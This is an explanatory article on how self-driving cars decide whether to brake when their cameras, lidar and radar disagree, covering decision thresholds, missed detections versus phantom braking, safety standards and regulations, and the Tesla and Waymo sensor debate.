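# Safety-first design in self-driving cars: what the car does when its sensors disagree

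## Why sensors disagree and what the safety-first rule says

A self-driving car observes the road with several kinds of sensor, usually cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected light). Each kind works on a different physical principle and so makes different mistakes. Sometimes one sensor reports an obstacle where another reports an empty lane, and the car has to act before anyone can find out which is correct. Under the safety-first rule, the car treats an obstacle as real if even one sensor reports it. This lowers the risk of hitting something but raises the risk of braking unnecessarily.

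Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry motorway when its lidar reports an object in the lane 120 m ahead, but its camera reports the same stretch of road clear. The car will reach the spot in four seconds. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d. If the car brakes at once, it needs 3.75 m/s², which is firm but not unusual. After one second of waiting, 90 m remain and it needs 5 m/s². After two seconds it needs 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of about 8 m/s² for ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. After three seconds it needs 15 m/s² and cannot stop in time. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the object at about 20 m/s.

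Waiting for better data also carries risk. But if the object the lidar detected is only spray behind a lorry, the car has braked unnecessarily on a motorway with traffic behind it.

### What each sensor measures, and how it goes wrong

A camera measures how much light arrives from each direction. Its images hold more information than the data from any other sensor on the car, and colour, texture and shape let software tell a cyclist from a road sign. The images don't record distance, so software has to infer it from an object's apparent size, the point where it touches the road or the way it shifts between frames. These estimates get worse with range. An object half a metre wide at 120 m spans about nine pixels in a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 50-degree view. Low sun can saturate the part of the image where the object stands. At night, there may be almost no light to measure beyond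 the headlights, and fog or a dirty lens reduces contrast. These conditions mostly make the camera miss things. False detections occur when the software misreads a scene, for instance by mistaking a shadow, a reflection on wet asphalt or a picture on the back of a van for a solid object.

The misreading usually happens in a neural network, a program that learns its task from labelled examples. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel et al., 2019), a white paper from eleven companies in and around the car industry, lists some weaknesses of these networks that matter when sensors disagree. Engineers train them on labels that express full confidence, and the networks tend to reproduce that confidence in unclear situations. Small shifts in the input can change their performance. They also cannot recognise that an object is of a kind missing from their training data, so a network may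 report a clear road when such an object is lying on it.

Lidar measures distance directly, which a camera does not. It sends out short pulses of infrared light and times the echoes, so distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. An echo from 120 m takes 800 nanoseconds to come back, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by only 15 cm. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works as well at night as by day. But raindrops, fog and spray also reflect the pulses. A dense plume behind a lorry can return a compact cluster of points much like the cluster from a solid object. The same droplets weaken the pulse before it reaches more distant objects, so a single rain shower can cause both false detections and missed obstacles. Very dark or mirror-like surfaces return little light to the scanner in any weather. Low objects can also fall between the scan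 lines. If the lines are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them at 120 m is about 42 cm, and a strip of tyre on the road is much flatter than that.

Radar does with radio waves roughly what lidar does with light. One set of antennas transmits the wave and another receives the reflections. According to *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving*, the sensor uses these reflections to determine an obstacle's position, the strength of its signal and its speed relative to the car. Radar's great advantages are that it measures speed directly, from the shift in frequency between the outgoing and returning waves, and that it works in fog and darkness. It has two well-known weaknesses. Metal reflects radio waves far better than flesh, wood or plastic, so a manhole cover or a drinks can may return a stronger signal than a child. Radar also separates directions poorly, especially in height.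 A beam five degrees tall covers almost 9 m at 100 m, enough to take in both the road surface and the underside of a bridge.

Radar measures height poorly, so it has trouble telling stationary objects on the road from those above it. From a car moving at 30 m/s, a bridge, a sign gantry, a crash barrier and a broken-down lorry all approach at 30 m/s. Radar measures speed best, but speed does not distinguish these objects. If the software keeps every stationary return, the car brakes for bridges, but if it discards them, the car can drive into the lorry. Radar came into cars to support adaptive cruise control, which follows moving vehicles, so discarding stationary returns did little harm. In a car that drives itself, discarding them leaves a serious gap.

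Wood and colleagues rate the camera as highly sensitive to weather, lidar as moderately sensitive and radar as robust. They conclude that no single sensor today can detect, classify and measure reliably in all conditions. The test platform in *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real World Environments* combines radar, lidar and cameras for the same reason, since each has weaknesses in conditions such as bright sunlight or heavy rain.

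The car is travelling at 30 m/s, and two explanations fit its sensor readings. Either the lidar is detecting spray and the road is clear, as the camera indicates, or there is an object that the camera has lost in the glare. The radar may not settle which is true, because a wooden pallet reflects little and a strong stationary return could come from the bridge behind it. Each sensor is behaving as expected given its physics.

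### Missed detections, false alarms and channels

The system can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real obstacle, which is called a missed detection or false negative. It can also report an obstacle that does not exist, which is called a false alarm, false positive or ghost. Braking caused by a false alarm is needless braking, which drivers and newspapers call phantom braking.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, uses one definition for both missed and invented objects. A perception task T assigns the correct description T(x) to every sensor input x, and a component C misperceives whenever its output C(x) differs from T(x). The paper also considers distance, because missing or inventing a vehicle may be hazardous close to the car and harmless far away. Only hazardous misperceptions enter the safety argument for the component. The paper groups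 errors into patterns, each of which assigns to every true scene a set of wrong descriptions of it. An engineer can then ask how often a pattern such as "vehicle ahead missing" occurs, and in which drives, instead of counting wrong video frames. A ghost that appears at 120 m for a single frame hardly matters, but one that persists until it is 50 m away leads to hard braking.

A channel is one sensor type and its own software, which together can determine whether the road is blocked without relying on other sensors. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the road. Two channels can contradict each other only if each produces its own result. If software merges the raw data before checking for obstacles, there may be no separate results to compare.

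When a camera detects nothing, this is evidence that the lane is clear only if the camera has a good view of it. A camera with the sun in its lens could detect nothing even if the lane were blocked. Wood and colleagues therefore want the sensor set to detect its own degradation, including blindness, misalignment and loss of calibration, partly by comparing sensors with one another. They point out that such comparisons can expose limits that a sensor cannot detect on its own, so a disagreement may be the first sign that a sensor has stopped working properly.

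### Why it matters whether someone is watching

The consequences of an error depend on who is driving. The usual scale, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the car at most warns or intervenes for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does. At Level 1 it steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, and the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, bringing the car to a state of minimal risk without help, and Level 5 extends this to all roads and conditions. In a driver assistance system, meaning anything up to Level 2, an attentive driver may still brake after a missed detection or press the accelerator after a false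 alarm, so designers can tolerate some missed detections to keep false alarms rare. At Level 4 nobody corrects either mistake. At Level 3 the person is a less reliable backup than they appear, because someone who was reading a moment ago is unlikely to understand the road and react within the four seconds of the example.

### The rule and the argument for it

In its strict form, the safety-first rule makes the car brake if at least one channel reports an obstacle. Engineers call this the any-one rule. With three channels, a majority rule would require two to agree, and a unanimity rule would require all three. The any-one rule leads to a collision only when all three channels miss the same obstacle at the same time, but it also makes the car brake for every channel's false alarms.

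The argument for accepting this is that a collision is usually much worse than an unnecessary stop. Let p be the probability that the reported object is real, given that the sensors disagree about it, and let a collision be K times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Braking is the better choice when p × K is greater than 1 − p, which means p is greater than 1/(K + 1). If a collision is a thousand times as bad, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real object is above roughly 0.1 per cent. At that ratio, an engineer who believes the lidar is wrong in 95 out of 100 such cases should still let the car brake.

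The strict rule never calculates p, the probability that a report is real. It treats every report from every channel as if it clears the threshold, which can be wrong for two reasons. First, a poor sensor may produce too many false alarms. With ten thousand for each true obstacle, p is well below 0.1 per cent, and the rule does more harm than good even if missing an obstacle is a thousand times as bad as stopping needlessly. Second, a needless stop may do more harm than the designer assumed, because many drivers follow too closely to stop in time. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a 45 m gap to avoid a crash, even with equally good brakes. With a 30 m gap, that driver would crash into the car.

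The same calculation gives a reason to act early. If the car had begun braking gently at 120 m, the driver 30 m behind would have had ample room, and the false alarm would have made the ride somewhat less comfortable and a little longer. The rule's drawbacks depend largely on how hard the car brakes and when.

Suppliers of emergency braking took a similar approach for cars with drivers. In Automotive IQ's *Are We There Yet?*, Andy Whydell, a product planner at the parts maker ZF TRW, describes a two-sensor system that might respond to a single sensor by building up brake pressure or braking lightly while it waits for the other to confirm, because any reduction in speed has a direct benefit. The article also includes the remark that false positives and false negatives are "equally bad", which contradicts the premise of the safety-first rule. The remark makes some sense for a driver assistance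 system, since a driver who has suffered a few needless stops may switch the system off and lose its protection. It is much harder to defend for a car with no driver, because nobody is there to brake when the system misses an obstacle.

Attackers can also interfere with sensors deliberately. Wood and colleagues count the use of several sensor types as a security benefit, because an attacker must deceive different devices at once to fool the whole system. Under the any-one rule, this is true for an attacker who wants to hide an obstacle, but one who only wants the car to stop needs to deceive just one sensor.

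### The 2019 white paper with a similar name

"Safety first" is also the title of the white paper that Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, FCA US, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen published on 2 July 2019. In their joint press release, the companies describe it as a non-binding framework for developing, testing and validating automated passenger cars. It covers Levels 3 and 4, and its overall goal is a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars should crash less, on average, than the average human driver. In the paper, Wood and colleagues accept that a system may do slightly worse than a human in some rare situations as long as the balance across all situations stays positive.

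Twelve principles follow from that goal, none of them about sensors that contradict one another. Five concern the vehicle and its development: security, data recording, passive safety (protecting occupants in a crash), safety assessment, and safe operation when components fail. Three concern the driving system, which must recognise its own limits, behave predictably in traffic, and stay within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions its makers built it for. The other four concern people: the user's responsibilities, handovers the user starts, handovers the car starts, and the effects of automation on the driver.

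The white paper discusses the matter in its later technical chapters but leaves the method open. Wood and colleagues call for "at least two, if not three" measurement technologies, so that two or more of them can detect most relevant objects. *Safety for Automated Driving*, a December 2019 slide deck about the white paper, calls for at least three. Wood and colleagues list some possible strategies for fusion, including checking whether each sensor's data are plausible, weighting the sources, and accumulating data over time. They add that every fusion algorithm needs its own analysis of how it handles input errors.

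These strategies differ from the safety-first rule and can work against it. A plausibility check may discard an object detected by the lidar because no other sensor supports it. A weighted combination may favor a high-confidence camera reading over the lidar's. Either could be a sound design, but both can drop a real obstacle that only one sensor reports. The white paper never states that the car must treat such an obstacle as real. Its planning section uses the phrase "safety-first principle" to mean that the car should expect other road users to break traffic rules and should respond defensively, treating right of way as something that others give.

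Wood and colleagues warn that a function which always plans for the worst case may create unacceptable risks itself, and that very defensive driving can confuse others and lead to an incident. They advise planning for the worst *reasonable* behaviour of other road users. Both warnings concern predicting what people will do, but the objection also applies to sensor conflicts. A car that stops for every plume of spray is planning for the worst case, and it exposes the drivers behind it to some of the risk.

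The white paper comes closest to the rule's logic when it discusses how a car determines whether it is still inside its operational design domain. Wrongly concluding that it is inside is dangerous, while wrongly concluding that it is outside only leads to a shutdown "carried out in a safe manner". (In that passage the false positive is the dangerous error, the reverse of the usage for obstacles.) The designers accept one kind of error to avoid a worse one. They can do so because the cautious reaction is itself safe, but whether that is true of a sudden stop on a motorway is disputed. In the paper's Highway Pilot example, the car reacts more gradually. When sensor vision deteriorates, it slows from a maximum of 130 km/h to 80 km/h, and it may resume normal driving once the problem is fixed, for example by cleaning the sensor.

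In December 2020 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a version of the white paper as a technical report, ISO/TR 4804. eSOL's *Delivering Safety of Automobiles Through Standards* (2022) explains that technical reports give information and set no requirements. ISO/TS 5083 replaced the report in April 2025. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) describes the new document as guidance for achieving and demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, from design through testing to the period after cars are on the road. ISO exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when the new document was published, and has listed it for revision since December 2025.

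## Setting limits for missed obstacles and needless braking

No combination of sensors avoids both missed obstacles and needless braking, so an engineer has to decide how often the car may make each error. With the same sensors, lowering one rate usually raises the other. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does and how often real obstacles appear.

### When one report justifies braking

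The previous section showed that the car should brake when the chance p that a report is true exceeds 1/(K + 1), where K is how many times worse a collision is than an unnecessary stop. It helps to split K into two harms, because they depend on different facts. Let H_miss be the harm of driving on when the obstacle is real, and H_false the harm of stopping when it is not. The car should then brake when

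p > H_false / (H_miss + H_false).

If the harm from missing an obstacle (H_miss) is 100 and the harm from braking needlessly (H_false) is 1, the car should brake when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. H_miss depends on the car's speed and on what the object turns out to be. A child and an empty cardboard box may return similar clusters of lidar points, so H_miss has to be an average over everything that could produce those points. H_false depends mainly on the traffic behind. On an empty road at night it is close to zero, and the car can stop for almost anything. If a lorry 15 m behind makes a needless stop ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

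The formula also assumes that braking prevents the collision. If the report comes so late that braking would only halve the harm, the threshold doubles to about 2 per cent.

### Why the frequency of real obstacles matters

The probability p that a reported obstacle is real depends on how often the car meets obstacles, as well as on the sensor. Because real obstacles are rare, most of a channel's reports may be false even if it detects every real obstacle. If a car meets r real obstacles an hour and such a channel adds f false alarms an hour, the share of true reports is p = r / (r + f).

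Suppose there is one real obstacle in the lane every 50 hours, so r is 0.02. The table uses the harms of 100 and 1 and compares a car that brakes for every report with one that ignores the channel.

| False alarms per hour | Chance that a report is true | Harm in 50 hours if the car always brakes | Harm in 50 hours if it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 2% | 50 | 100 |
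| 2 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 500 | 100 |

At 0.1 false alarms an hour, five out of six reports are false, but braking for every report still does much less harm than ignoring them all. The two policies do equal harm at two false alarms an hour, which is r multiplied by the ratio of a collision's harm to a needless stop's. At ten an hour, the car would make 500 needless stops to avoid one collision, and ignoring the reports would do less harm.

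Whether the car should brake when a channel reports an obstacle therefore depends on where it is driving. In a town where someone steps into the road once an hour, ten false alarms an hour still leave a 9 per cent chance that a report is true, and the car should brake. On the motorway in the table, it should not. But if the car ignored the channel there, it would hit an obstacle every 50 hours unless another sensor reported the obstacle, so the engineer cannot accept that policy either. The channel needs fewer false alarms or a second sensor to check it.

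A second sensor changes p by an amount that depends on how well it can see. Suppose the lidar with 0.1 false alarms an hour is paired with a camera that never shares those false alarms but misses 5 per cent of real obstacles. The lidar alone then reports a real obstacle 0.001 times an hour and a ghost 0.1 times an hour. When only the lidar reports an obstacle, the chance that it is right is about 1 per cent, almost exactly at the threshold. If low sun makes the camera miss half of all obstacles, the chance rises to 9 per cent. If the camera misses only one in a hundred, it falls to 0.2 per cent. Under the strict safety-first rule, the car brakes in all these cases.

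### Which misses count, and how many

The threshold determines how the car responds to a report, but it doesn't cap the number of crashes, because a car can respond correctly to every report and still hit obstacles its sensors never report. The engineer also needs a limit on missed detections, and must first decide which misses count.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, an Intel paper on acceptable failure rates, Weast (2020) counts only failures that could lead to a crash. Overlooking something 50 m off the side of the road does not count, because seeing it would not have changed what the car did. Weast also questions whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60. To decide which failures matter, the paper uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distances a car must keep and how it must respond when it gets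 too close.

A dark surface that returns little light in one lidar sweep will probably return little in the next, so a sensor that measures the distance to an obstacle ten times during an approach does not get ten independent chances to detect it. Treating the measurements as independent can make the estimated chance of detection over the whole encounter too optimistic. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by assuming the worst and crediting the sensor only with its best single measurement during the approach.

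Their safety target is an upper bound on expected harm per kilometre or per hour. In their example, the car is allowed at most one collision in 100,000 km, and stationary objects block the lane less than once per 100 km. The car may therefore fail to brake for at most one object in a thousand. Both the frequency of objects and the detection rate are estimates, so their uncertainties add up. If the engineer is 95 per cent confident of each, confidence in the combined claim is at least 90 per cent.

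BMW used a more elaborate version of this method for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method with numbers chosen for clarity, which makes them less realistic. The framework starts from a positive risk balance, the goal that Wood and colleagues set in the 2019 white paper. For light, severe and fatal injuries separately, the system must cause injuries less often than human drivers do, by a safety factor greater than one. The example assumes ten deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, or 10⁻⁸ an hour.

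The engineers then list the hazardous situations the car might meet and give each a share of the total risk. Some need no safety measure. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause a severe injury about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour even if the car never reacted, and Werling and colleagues accept that risk. Other hazards are best avoided by leaving out the function that creates them. In another of their examples, automatic lane changes would require a lower failure rate than the planned sensors can achieve, so the engineers omit the function.

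The remaining hazards need a limit on failures. In the worked case, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car has to notice it and stop. The risk is a product of four factors:

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × chance of no reaction × chance of a collision × chance that the collision is fatal.

In the example, fleet data show one such encounter every 50 hours, or 0.02 an hour. If the car doesn't react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 0.002 deaths an hour. The budget for this hazard is 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, a tenth of the example's human rate. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 0.002 gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the car may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million.

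Frequent obstacles make a report more believable, but they also tighten this limit. If the lane were blocked every 5 hours, the car could fail only once in 20 million encounters. Even a low failure rate adds up across a large fleet. A million cars, each driving 300 hours a year at exactly 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, would cause about one death every three years from this hazard alone. Weast makes the same point about injury crashes, which human drivers cause about once in 50,000 hours. A car that caused one every million hours would crash 20 times less often, but a million such cars would average one crash for every hour they all drove.

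No test programme can show directly that the BMW limit holds. Werling and colleagues estimate that the car would have to handle about two million blocked lanes without a failure, and that one car would need 100 million hours on the road to encounter that many. They conclude that the car needs redundancy, and they spread the task over three channels that vote.

### Does needless braking need a limit of its own?

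Weast treats false alarms as a minor problem. A car that brakes or swerves for nothing makes its passengers uncomfortable, but it causes no crash "so long as other drivers are maintaining safe distances". On this view, missed detections are the main safety concern.

The condition is hard for the driver behind to meet. In the earlier example of an emergency stop from 30 m/s, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react needed a gap of 45 m even with equally good brakes. If that driver brakes at only 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 64 m. Weast writes in the same paper that human drivers often follow too closely to be sure of avoiding a car that brakes suddenly. If so, the condition is often not met, and in those cases we can't conclude that false alarms cause only discomfort.

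The RSS model comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems that Intel owned by the time Weast's paper appeared. They take false alarms more seriously. They warn that a "safety-critic ghost", a harmless situation that the sensing system reports as dangerous, may itself be dangerous if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car behind it. They set the same limit on ghosts as on missed dangers, with an overall target of 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour caused by the automated car. They also observe that motorway drivers at 30 m/s commonly leave much less than 45 m to the car in front.

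Blame accounts for part of the difference. Under the RSS rules, a driver who follows too closely and hits the car ahead is responsible for the crash, so an engineer who counts only crashes that are the automated car's fault could leave this one out. Werling and colleagues exclude some crashes that other people cause, but only those that the automated system cannot prevent. That exclusion does not cover a crash behind a car that stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there, because the car could have prevented the crash by not stopping. Whether the car could have prevented the crash seems a better test than fault, since people in both cars can be hurt whoever is to blame.

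Vaicenavicius and colleagues go further than Weast and say that false braking may make the car useless "but never unsafe". This is correct in their model, where the road has only one car and some stationary objects, but it does not carry over to a road with traffic.

The danger also depends on speed and on how hard the car brakes. At 60 km/h, the speed limit of the BMW system, the same driver needs a gap of 31 m instead of 64 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to answer the worry that fog might cause many ghosts at once. They expect the car to slow down when its sensors work badly in fog, and a needless emergency stop at low speed is not dangerous. Gentle braking reduces the gap even more. If the car in front brakes at only 3 m/s² from 30 m/s, the driver behind needs about 7 m.

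Werling and colleagues therefore write two kinds of safety requirement. The car must avoid a collision in one situation and "avoid unnecessary braking above comfort level" in another. The second requirement allows the car to slow slightly for an obstacle that isn't there, but not to make an emergency stop for it. Their voting channels must satisfy both requirements.

Their formula for hazards that can arise at any moment of a drive also yields a limit on needless emergency stops. Suppose someone is following too closely for a fifth of the driving time, one needless emergency stop in ten then leads to a rear-end crash, and one such crash in a thousand is fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, the car may make at most

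10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001) = 5 × 10⁻⁵

needless emergency stops an hour, or one every 20,000 hours. These inputs are guesses, and an engineer would have to replace them with crash data. Even so, the result shows why the threshold is not enough. With 0.1 false alarms an hour, a report is true 17 per cent of the time and the car should brake. If it made an emergency stop each time, it would exceed this limit by a factor of 2,000. Braking is the better response to every single report, yet a car that follows this policy stops for nothing far too often. The engineer has to bring in a better channel or another sensor's evidence, or make the car's first reaction gentle enough to do little harm.

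### What the standards ask for

The international standards divide sensor errors by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, so it applies when a faulty circuit makes the lidar report an object that is not there. ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short without any fault, so it applies when a lidar working as designed detects spray and reports it as an object. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and covers, for example, the training data of a neural network that misread the lidar points. Vaicenavicius and colleagues offer a rough analogy in which ISO 21448 governs the safety of the driver and ISO 26262 governs the safety of the rest of the car's electronics.

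Under ISO 26262, the maker identifies hazards, derives safety requirements from them and checks that the hardware and software meet those requirements. This process assumes that the specified behaviour is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes: if the specification does not tell the car to slow down for them, failing to slow down is not a malfunction, and the process never produces a safety requirement for it. The standard also calls for engineers to correct every error they find. This is impossible for sensors, since some pedestrian will always go undetected in some combination of light, clothing and weather.

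The standard does not take a figure such as 5 × 10⁻⁷ as an input either. Engineers instead grade each hazard by how often the situation arises, whether the driver or others could avert the harm, and how severe the harm would be. Together, the grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. BMW's blocked lane is rated ASIL B, the second-lowest level, but an engineer cannot tell from that rating alone how many obstacles the car may miss. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does tie its four levels to failure rates. If encounters are 50 hours apart, one failure in two million encounters is 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, which is on the border between the two strictest of those levels.

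ISO 21448 is more relevant to sensors that disagree. Under this standard, the maker should study scenarios in which perception or decision-making could cause harm, improve the function repeatedly, and keep monitoring cars after release. For Level 3 and above, it also suggests breaking down the whole vehicle's risk limit into limits for its components. Werling and colleagues object that it is vague about how to do this. They see the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already worked out the error rates the machine-learning component must achieve. ISO/TS 5083, described in the previous section, applies to the automated vehicle as a whole.

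Werling and colleagues find the standards adequate up to Level 2, because the driver is there to help. A maker can limit how hard a lane-keeping system turns the wheel, so that the driver can always correct it, and rely on the driver to handle the milder errors that remain. One lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and road tests can show that a system meets that rate. At Level 3, the maker can no longer rely on the driver to correct these errors.

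### What regulators test

The United States has a rule on needless braking by driver-assistance systems. Standard No. 127 of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and other light vehicles. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes two tests at 80 km/h in which the car must not brake hard. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick. In the other, it passes between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart. The system passes if it adds less than 0.25 g, about 2.5 m/s², to whatever braking the driver applies. Like BMW's requirement, the rule allows gentle braking even when it is needless.

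Both tests target known weaknesses of radar, which may mistake the plate for an obstacle or merge the two dummy cars into one. They omit other common causes of false alarms. The standard rules out testing in rain or fog, towards a low sun, or under bridges and sign gantries, so a car that brakes for spray or for bridges could pass. The tests also provide little evidence of how often a car brakes needlessly, because the measured part of each run lasts only about five seconds. A car with a random false alarm every ten hours would almost certainly pass.

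The standard forbids carmakers to fit a switch that takes the system out of compliance, with narrow exceptions such as towing. Drivers who have had several needless stops therefore generally can't turn the system off, which makes the limit on false alarms more important.

NHTSA amended the standard in November 2024 after manufacturers and others petitioned for changes. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test. The false-activation tests remain in the current text. UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in Europe, Japan and many other countries, requires systems to be designed to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent.

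Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the US standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the date to September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light, a problem of acting too late or not at all. The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it would further endanger road users.

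## Deciding whether to use more than one kind of sensor

A single channel rarely meets both limits from the previous section, and most companies building self-driving cars use cameras, radar and lidar together. Tesla instead began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra kinds of sensor make a car less safe. If he is right, an engineer could avoid conflicts between sensors by fitting only one kind.

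### Why Tesla removed its radar

Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, traces the case for several kinds of sensor to two desert races held in 2004 and 2005 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the first, a vehicle called Sandstorm carried cameras, lidar and radar and covered 7.4 of the 142 miles, farther than any rival. A year later Stanley, with the same kinds of sensor, finished a 132-mile course. Miller credits the software that merged Stanley's data into one consistent model. The comparison is imperfect because Sandstorm stopped when it got stuck on a rock, but it suggests that a car with several kinds of sensor also needs software that combines their data well.

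Musk rejected the consensus in April 2019, when he called lidar "a fool's errand" at a company event. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued at the event that people drive with eyes and a brain, and that road builders design signs and traffic lights for eyes. He concluded that any self-driving car needs software that understands images, and he regarded lidar as a "crutch" that gave a false sense of progress. Tesla's cars still had a forward radar at the time. The company began dropping it from the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and from its larger models in 2022.

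Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes private messages that Musk sent the site's editor that May. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote. He also conceded that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. The editor pointed him to existing high-resolution radars and got no reply.

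In August 2025 Musk made a broader claim on X, writing that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." He asked "which one wins?" when they disagree with the cameras, and said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. A better radar would answer his 2021 argument, which was about the quality of one sensor, but the 2025 argument is about disagreement itself and would count against any second kind of sensor, however good.

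### How an extra sensor can make a car worse

Musk's worry is justified under the any-one rule. If a camera raises 0.1 false alarms an hour and a radar raises two, a car that brakes for either will brake unnecessarily about 21 times as often as a car with only the camera.

Merging the data before deciding can also make things worse. Suppose the camera software gives each stretch of road a score, which averages 0 for empty stretches and 3 for blocked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the car brakes at any score above 1.5, it misses 6.7 per cent of the blocked stretches and brakes for 6.7 per cent of the empty ones. Real systems do far better, but large errors make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose the car also has a poor radar, whose scores average only 1 for blocked stretches, with the same standard deviation and with errors unrelated to the camera's. In the table,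 the engineer always sets the braking threshold halfway between the two averages, so the two error rates are equal.

| What the software uses | Missed obstacles, and also false alarms |
|---|---|
| Camera alone, clear view | 6.7% |
| Camera and poor radar, scores simply added | 7.9% |
| Camera and poor radar, camera given three times the weight | 5.7% |
| Camera alone in glare, blocked stretches now scoring 1 | 31% |
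| Camera in glare and poor radar, scores simply added | 24% |

The second row shows the case Musk described in 2021, where the radar adds more noise than information. In the third row the same radar helps, because the software weights each sensor by how well it separates blocked road from empty road. With the right weights, a second sensor can't make the decision worse on average, since the software could always give it a weight of zero. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, likewise says that combining sensors gives a better estimate than any one sensor.

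The right weights change with conditions. Simple addition is a mistake in clear weather but correct in this example's glare, so the software has to estimate how well each sensor is working at the moment. Musk's argument is strongest against designs that can't do this. Miller describes Tesla's old radar as a separate stream with "hard overrides", which suggests that its errors could affect braking with little correction from the other sensors. Removing that radar may well have improved that system.

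Adding sensors also complicates the logic for handling conflicts. Three channels that can each report "blocked" or "clear" produce eight combinations, and in six of them the channels disagree. If each channel can also be blind, there are 27 combinations. Engineers have to define and test a response to every one, and some will occur so rarely on the road that a programming error could go unnoticed for years. Misaligned sensors create further conflicts. At 30 m/s, a timing error of 50 milliseconds between two sensors puts the same object in two places 1.5 m apart. At 120 m, a one-degree error in a sensor's mounting shifts an object sideways by about 2 m, enough to move it into the next lane.

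Using more kinds of sensors also takes money and engineers' time. According to Miller, a Waymo car in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. Cheap hardware let Tesla collect data from over a billion miles of driving by then, compared with about 10 million for Waymo, and neural networks improve with more data. Engineers who are aligning lidars have less time to work on the image software, which the car needs with or without lidar.

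The cost argument against using more than one kind of sensor has weakened as prices have fallen. Miller puts the price of one early automotive lidar at over $75,000 in 2007, and that of later ones from the same maker at around $500 in volume by 2020. Using several kinds of sensor still adds complexity, which Waymo acknowledges.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in a growing number of US cities, uses all three kinds of sensor. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov defended that choice, without naming Tesla, in a talk reported in August 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that using more sensors brings higher performance "but also means higher complexity". He granted that people drive with just their eyes, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for a car that only has to match a human driver or assist one. But for a driverless car meant to be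 much safer than people, he said, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that Dolgov, in the same talk, described reliability as a ladder of nines, where each step, such as from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes roughly ten times the work of the one before. If a company picks the technology with the fastest early progress, that technology may stop improving well before it is good enough to drive alone.

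A rough calculation shows how such a ceiling could arise. In the BMW example from the previous section, the car is allowed to miss at most one blocked lane in two million. Suppose glare or dust completely hides the obstacle from the camera in one blocked lane in 10,000. Training can't recover what the image doesn't contain, so a car relying on cameras alone misses at least one obstacle in 10,000, which is 200 times the limit. If a lidar fails in only one in a thousand of those cases, both sensors miss the obstacle in one blocked lane in ten million, which is within the limit. This depends on the lidar working when the camera fails, and in dense fog both may fail.

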